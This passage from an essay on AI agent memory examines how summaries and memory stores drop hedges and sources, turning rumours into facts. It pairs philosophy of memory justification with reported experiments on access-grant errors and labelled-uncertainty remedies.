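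Chance also affects how much a summary leaves out, since a model picks its words partly at random. Cim and colleagues found that repeated summaries of one history differ in length as well as content. They divided the standard deviation of the length by its average, so 0 per cent would mean that all ten summaries of a history were equally long. Depending on the model, the result was between 20 and 34 per cent for histories of 4,000 tokens and between 43 and 172 per cent for histories of 96,000 tokens. Asking for more detail did not make the summaries of short histories consistently more stable.

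Cim and colleagues propose dividing a long history into blocks, summarising each in a separate call and joining the results. They suggest blocks of 4,000 tokens, because the models were generally most consistent at that length. In each call, the model can also read everything before the block, so it doesn't lose the context.

These measurements compare whole summaries, so they don't show which facts survive. Two summaries can differ greatly in wording and length but both contain "3 of 10 requests failed". Two others can be nearly identical except that one replaces the count with "at least one". Suppose an agent restarts the service only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that the service is faulty. If the compressor keeps the count, the agent should be 95 per cent sure and restart the service, but if another run on the same log leaves only "at least one", it should be 69 per cent sure and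 leave the service running.

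## What happens to a tentative belief when its hedge is lost?

Entry (e) in the invented summary is "The supplier's interface changed on Tuesday". In the history, this claim was qualified with "possibly, according to one forum post". The compressor made the claim stronger by leaving out the doubt and the source. Suppose that one in four such posts turns out to be right. Before the compaction, the agent should have been about 25 per cent confident that the interface had changed, and checking the supplier's documentation would have been a sensible next step. An agent that believes the entry as written may start rewriting the payment code for an interface that doesn't exist.

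*LProp* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in AI agents, describes the general risk that a tentative judgement passed on without its uncertainty may be treated as a reliable premise in later steps.

Losing the hedge has made the agent more confident without giving it more warrant. Under preservationism, the agent has no earlier warrant for the unhedged belief that the interface changed, because its old warrant covered only the belief that the interface had *possibly* changed.

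### Is a hedge part of the content or part of the force?

We can describe the agent's belief before the compaction either as full acceptance that the interface has possibly changed or as tentative acceptance that it has changed. "Possibly" belongs to the belief's content on the first description and to its force on the second. Burge thinks memory must preserve both content and force.

If the hedge is part of the belief's content, dropping it leaves the agent with a different belief. The claim that a retained belief keeps its warrant then doesn't apply, because the agent hasn't retained the original belief. Dropping the hedge amounts to inferring "p" from "possibly p", which is a bad inference.

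If the hedge is force, the agent already had an attitude to the claim that is now in the summary. Frise's formula for the keeping claim requires a justified belief that the person retains, but it sets no condition on how firmly she holds it. Suppose the history contained "probably", and the agent was rightly 70 per cent confident. If that counts as a justified belief, the formula implies that the belief is still prima facie justified after the compressor removes "probably", even though the agent now treats the matter as settled. A preservationist therefore has to add a condition like Owens's, that a belief kept in memory may not be firmer than the evidence warrants.

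The repair also depends on which description is correct. If only the force has changed, an agent that discovers the missing hedge can keep entry (e) and lower its confidence, because the forum post still gives the claim a little support. If the content has changed, the agent should replace the unhedged belief with the original cautious one.

The phrase "according to one forum post" is easier to classify as part of the content, because it makes the sentence about a post instead of the supplier. The agent had excellent warrant for believing that a post reported a change, since it had read the post, but that belief is no longer in the summary.

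It also matters whose doubt the compressor dropped. If the poster wrote that the interface "may have changed", nobody ever presented the unhedged claim as true. But the poster may have stated it without a hedge, and the agent may have added "possibly" because it distrusts forums. In that case, if Burge's Acceptance Principle covers forum posts, the agent had some entitlement to believe the claim, and its distrust was a defeater. Losing "possibly" would then resemble what happened to Nora, and Lackey could say that the belief had improved, provided that the distrust was unfounded. The agent can't tell from the unhedged entry whose doubt was lost.

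### Can the flat entry justify itself?

Some philosophers would judge the agent less harshly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to John Pollock the view that seeming to remember something is enough by itself to justify believing it. On this view, reading entry (e) may give the agent prima facie justification for believing that the interface changed, whatever its original grounds were.

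The objection is that, on this view, careless recording can justify an agent in holding a stronger belief. If the compressor had copied the word "possibly", the agent would have been justified only in suspecting a change. Because the compressor dropped the word, the agent is justified in believing that there was one, although it has learned nothing more about the supplier. The encyclopedia describes a related argument by Teroni about forgotten defeaters. He accepts that seeming to recollect something explains why a person is inclined to judge it true, but denies that it explains why the judgement is justified.

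A defender of Pollock's view could compare the agent to someone whose new glasses make grey cars look blue. She has prima facie justification for believing that the car outside is blue, and the fault lies with the optician. The comparison fits self-summary less well, because the model that relies on the summary also wrote it. Once the wearer finds out about the glasses, she can't still trust the colours she sees. Similarly, an agent that learns that its compressor drops hedges has an undercutting defeater for every entry that appears without one.

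The encyclopedia also mentions a version by Schroer, in which seeming to remember something supports it indirectly, by justifying the belief that one justifiably believed it in the past. The agent had no such past belief in the case of entry (e). It might still be justified in thinking that it did, but only if it has no reason to suspect that compressors turn guesses into statements. So how often compressors do this matters in both versions.

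### What memory systems do with casual remarks

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that use a language model to extract facts from conversations and store them for an agent to use in later sessions. In each trial, a user remarked that their colleague Alice had become an admin, a role that gives her wide access to the company's systems. When one rambling message mentioned in passing that "Alice made admin last Friday", mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026."

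Both products stored the promotion as a plain fact in every trial, with no sign that a user had only mentioned it. A third store, which kept each message word for word and recorded who said it, never did this.

The remarks that Kwon describes as hedged are casual in tone but definite about the promotion, with no word like "probably". The products therefore lost the source of the claim, and these trials provide little evidence about what happens to an expressed doubt. Keeping the original wording also did little good by itself. Of five models that later made decisions from the word-for-word store, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more cautious.

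A smaller test in the same paper did use real hedges, in remarks about twelve people given to Zep, a product that stores facts as a network and updates them over time. Zep never recorded "probably an admin" as a plain fact, but it recorded "rumor has it" claims that way in 11 of the 12 cases. It also removed the source from all 12 claims that had one, though it kept the original messages.

*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) introduces the term "factwashing" for a rewrite that keeps a claim but loses who said it, how sure they were or when it held. The paper's program detects such losses by comparing a stored memory with its source, and it flagged 5 of 8 pieces of hedged hearsay that mem0 had stored. The figure is rough because the program misses unfamiliar ways of expressing doubt and about a quarter of its flags on real output are false alarms. But it suggests that hedges sometimes survive.

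All this work comes from one independent researcher's preprints and uses artificial scenarios. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, a larger study with newer models, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the user stated a claim directly in one conversation, while in the other the same claim came only from a less authoritative source, such as a third party's report or a suggestion by the assistant. They gave the conversations to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, under seven sets of instructions for writing memories.

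When the claim came from the weaker source, the models left it out 74.0 per cent of the time, stored it with its limits intact 8.2 per cent of the time, and stored it without them 17.8 per cent of the time. An agent reads only the claims that the model stored, and about two thirds of the stored claims from the weaker source (17.8 out of 26.0) had lost their limits.

Flattened claims also damage the entries around them. Suppose a history contains 70 well-supported claims, of which 95 per cent are true, and 30 tentative ones, of which 40 per cent are true. If the compressor keeps every hedge, 95 per cent of the flat entries are true. If it keeps all the claims and drops every hedge, the figure is

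$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.785$$

If a summary is present evidence, the loss of a hedge should also make the agent less confident of "All 412 tests pass", because it can't tell which unhedged entries began as guesses. A preservationist would say the entry about the tests has kept its full warrant.

These studies tested memory stores. Compaction summaries may behave differently, because they are usually longer than stored memories and the compressor can access the agent's whole task. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines summaries that agents write for themselves, looking for permissions and requirements that the record contradicts. In its main example, an agent's summary turns someone's rejection of an action into a requirement to get approval first. As in the memory studies, the summary keeps the item's topic but changes its standing.

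### Which wording makes an agent act?

Kwon's June study also tested how much the wording matters once it is in the agent's memory. The agent had to grant a request for access, deny it, or pass it to a human. Alice was a viewer, the lowest of four levels, but the agent's memory contained some version of the false claim that she was an admin. The table gives the percentage of 72 requests that each model wrongly granted.

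| Claim in memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, attributed to a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Alice is reportedly an admin | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 68 |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| Recorded as admin, never verified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

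The 81 per cent figure depends on the mix of requests, so it is not a general error rate. The important result is the drop from the first row. Including "probably" reduced wrong approvals to between 0 and 40 per cent, while naming a user as the source made a large difference for only one model.

When Kwon reversed the case, so that Alice was an admin but the memory flatly described her as a viewer, all three models tested denied her access she should have had, so the agents weren't simply inclined to say yes. In another task, where the agents approved expenses from a remembered budget, "probably" had a much less consistent effect. It reduced Haiku's wrong approvals from 38 to 5 per cent, but Sonnet's only to 33 per cent, and it didn't reduce GPT-4o-mini's at all.

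The word "reportedly" made almost no difference, and the reason varied by model. Kwon read the explanations that three of the models gave for 19 approvals each. GPT-4o-mini and Llama never mentioned that the evidence was weak. Sonnet mentioned it in 18 of its 19 explanations but granted access anyway. On the modest definition of belief, GPT-4o-mini and Llama believed without reservation that Alice was an admin, even though the hedge was still in their memory. So a summary can preserve a hedge word for word without making the agent's belief any more tentative.

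Most of these models are old. The newer GPT-5.4 wrongly granted nothing when the hedge was a word like "probably", and only 5 per cent when it was hearsay. Newer models may therefore ignore hedges less often, but they still can't respond to a hedge that the compressor has deleted.

Telling the agent to distrust its memory does not solve the problem, because all five models then passed every request to a human, even when the memory was correct. Adding a second source worked. When three of the models could also consult a staff directory that listed Alice's true role, they decided all 30 requests correctly. The directory was accurate by design, so the result doesn't show what happens when the second source is also wrong. For entry (e), the second source would be the supplier's documentation. If it confirms the change, the agent has new warrant for the unhedged belief and no longer needs to rely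 on the warrant for its earlier, tentative one.

### When a true remark goes out of date

A memory can also become too strong even if no one ever doubted it. In another of Kwon's tests, a user correctly said that Alice was an admin, but she later went back to being a viewer. When the correction came in the same conversation, both mem0 and LangMem updated their records, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened outside that conversation, both still listed Alice as an admin, and the agent wrongly granted 11 requests with mem0 and 12 with LangMem.

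As with Matthen's chef, the belief that Alice *had been* promoted is still warranted, but the belief that she is an admin *now* needs further support. Kwon writes that the stored fact doesn't show how old it is. This is true of LangMem's record, which placed the promotion "last week" and so became less accurate every week. But mem0's record included an approximate date, so a careful agent could have asked whether the information was still current.

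Some designs record this kind of doubt separately. *WorldLines* (2026) describes a memory for household robots that marks each fact as fresh, stale, uncertain or contradicted. A fact counts as fresh only if the robot observed it directly and nothing relevant has happened since. By that rule, Alice's role would never have counted as fresh, because the agent learned it only from a remark.

### Giving the hedge its own label

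The simplest remedy is to ask the compressor to keep hedges. In a small test, Kwon told the model that extracts the facts never to upgrade a tentative claim into a settled one. Wrong approvals based on hedged hearsay fell from 45 to 10 per cent, and the model still recorded confident statements as confident. Zhan and colleagues also found that models required to keep a particular claim left out its limits in 55.8 per cent of cases, but in only 9.9 per cent when they were also told to preserve its source and uncertainty.

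Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, asked whether the form of the hedge affects its survival. The study used 60 claims on subjects from medicine to scheduling, and wrote each of them in two ways. One version put the source and the degree of certainty in brackets after the claim. The other gave them lines of their own, labelled SOURCE and CERTAINTY. In that form, entry (e) would read:

- The supplier's interface changed on Tuesday
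- SOURCE: one forum post
- CERTAINTY: unconfirmed

A model then compressed each claim, together with seven unrelated notes, into at most 25 or 12 words. In a second call, the same model judged from the compressed text alone whether the claim appeared as fact, appeared with a qualification, or was missing.

On Claude Haiku 4.5, the qualification survived in 30.3 per cent of trials with labels and 14.4 per cent with brackets. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it survived in 56.1 per cent with labels and 40.8 per cent with brackets. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction before testing them, and found almost the same difference on Haiku (28.6 against 13.1 per cent).

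Length does not explain why the labelled version worked better than the bracketed one. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the bracketed version made it longer than the labelled one but did not help on either model. Stating the source and certainty in full sentences worked about as well as labels, although the data can't rule out a modest difference.

Even with labels, Haiku lost the qualification in more than two thirds of trials. In many of those, it dropped the whole claim. A preservationist would consider this less serious, because an agent with no record of a claim has no unwarranted belief in it. At the 25-word limit, Haiku stored the claim as unqualified fact in 11 per cent of trials with labels and 28 per cent with brackets. Those limits are very tight, and with more room the advantage of labels was small. Kwon draws no conclusion from that small advantage, so labels may matter less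 in a compaction summary of a thousand tokens or more.

Kwon compares the labels to a grammatical feature. In many languages, as Alexandra Aikhenvald's *Evidentiality* (2004) describes, speakers have to mark whether they saw something happen, inferred it or heard it from someone else. English speakers can add "apparently" or "I'm told", but neither they nor a compressor writing in English has to. If the summary format required a marker, the compressor could not omit it from entry (e), but it could still choose the wrong one. A rumour labelled as established would be worse than an unlabelled one, and a check that every field is filled in would not catch the error.

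The agent also has to heed the label. In Kwon's June study, a note that a remembered clearance had never been checked made no difference to two of the five models. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, naming the source in a memory's text reduced unauthorised actions only from 50.3 to 40.5 per cent, while a separate label stating what the agent could use the memory for reduced them to 5.8 per cent. For entry (e), a label such as "check before changing any code" might therefore work better than "unconfirmed".

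A number could record the degree of doubt more precisely. *Belief Memory* (2026) proposes storing several possible conclusions with a confidence score for each, but warns that the scores, which a language model supplies, are not calibrated probabilities. If entry (e) had a score of 0.25, we could not assume without checking that one in four entries with that score is true.

Labels helped least when sources disagreed, and on Sonnet they made practically no difference for those claims. Kwon suggests this is because a single SOURCE field has to hold two conflicting reports. Suppose the forum post reports a change on Tuesday, but the supplier's status page shows none. The agent needs both reports to decide whether to edit the code, but a compressor with room for one source may record only the post.
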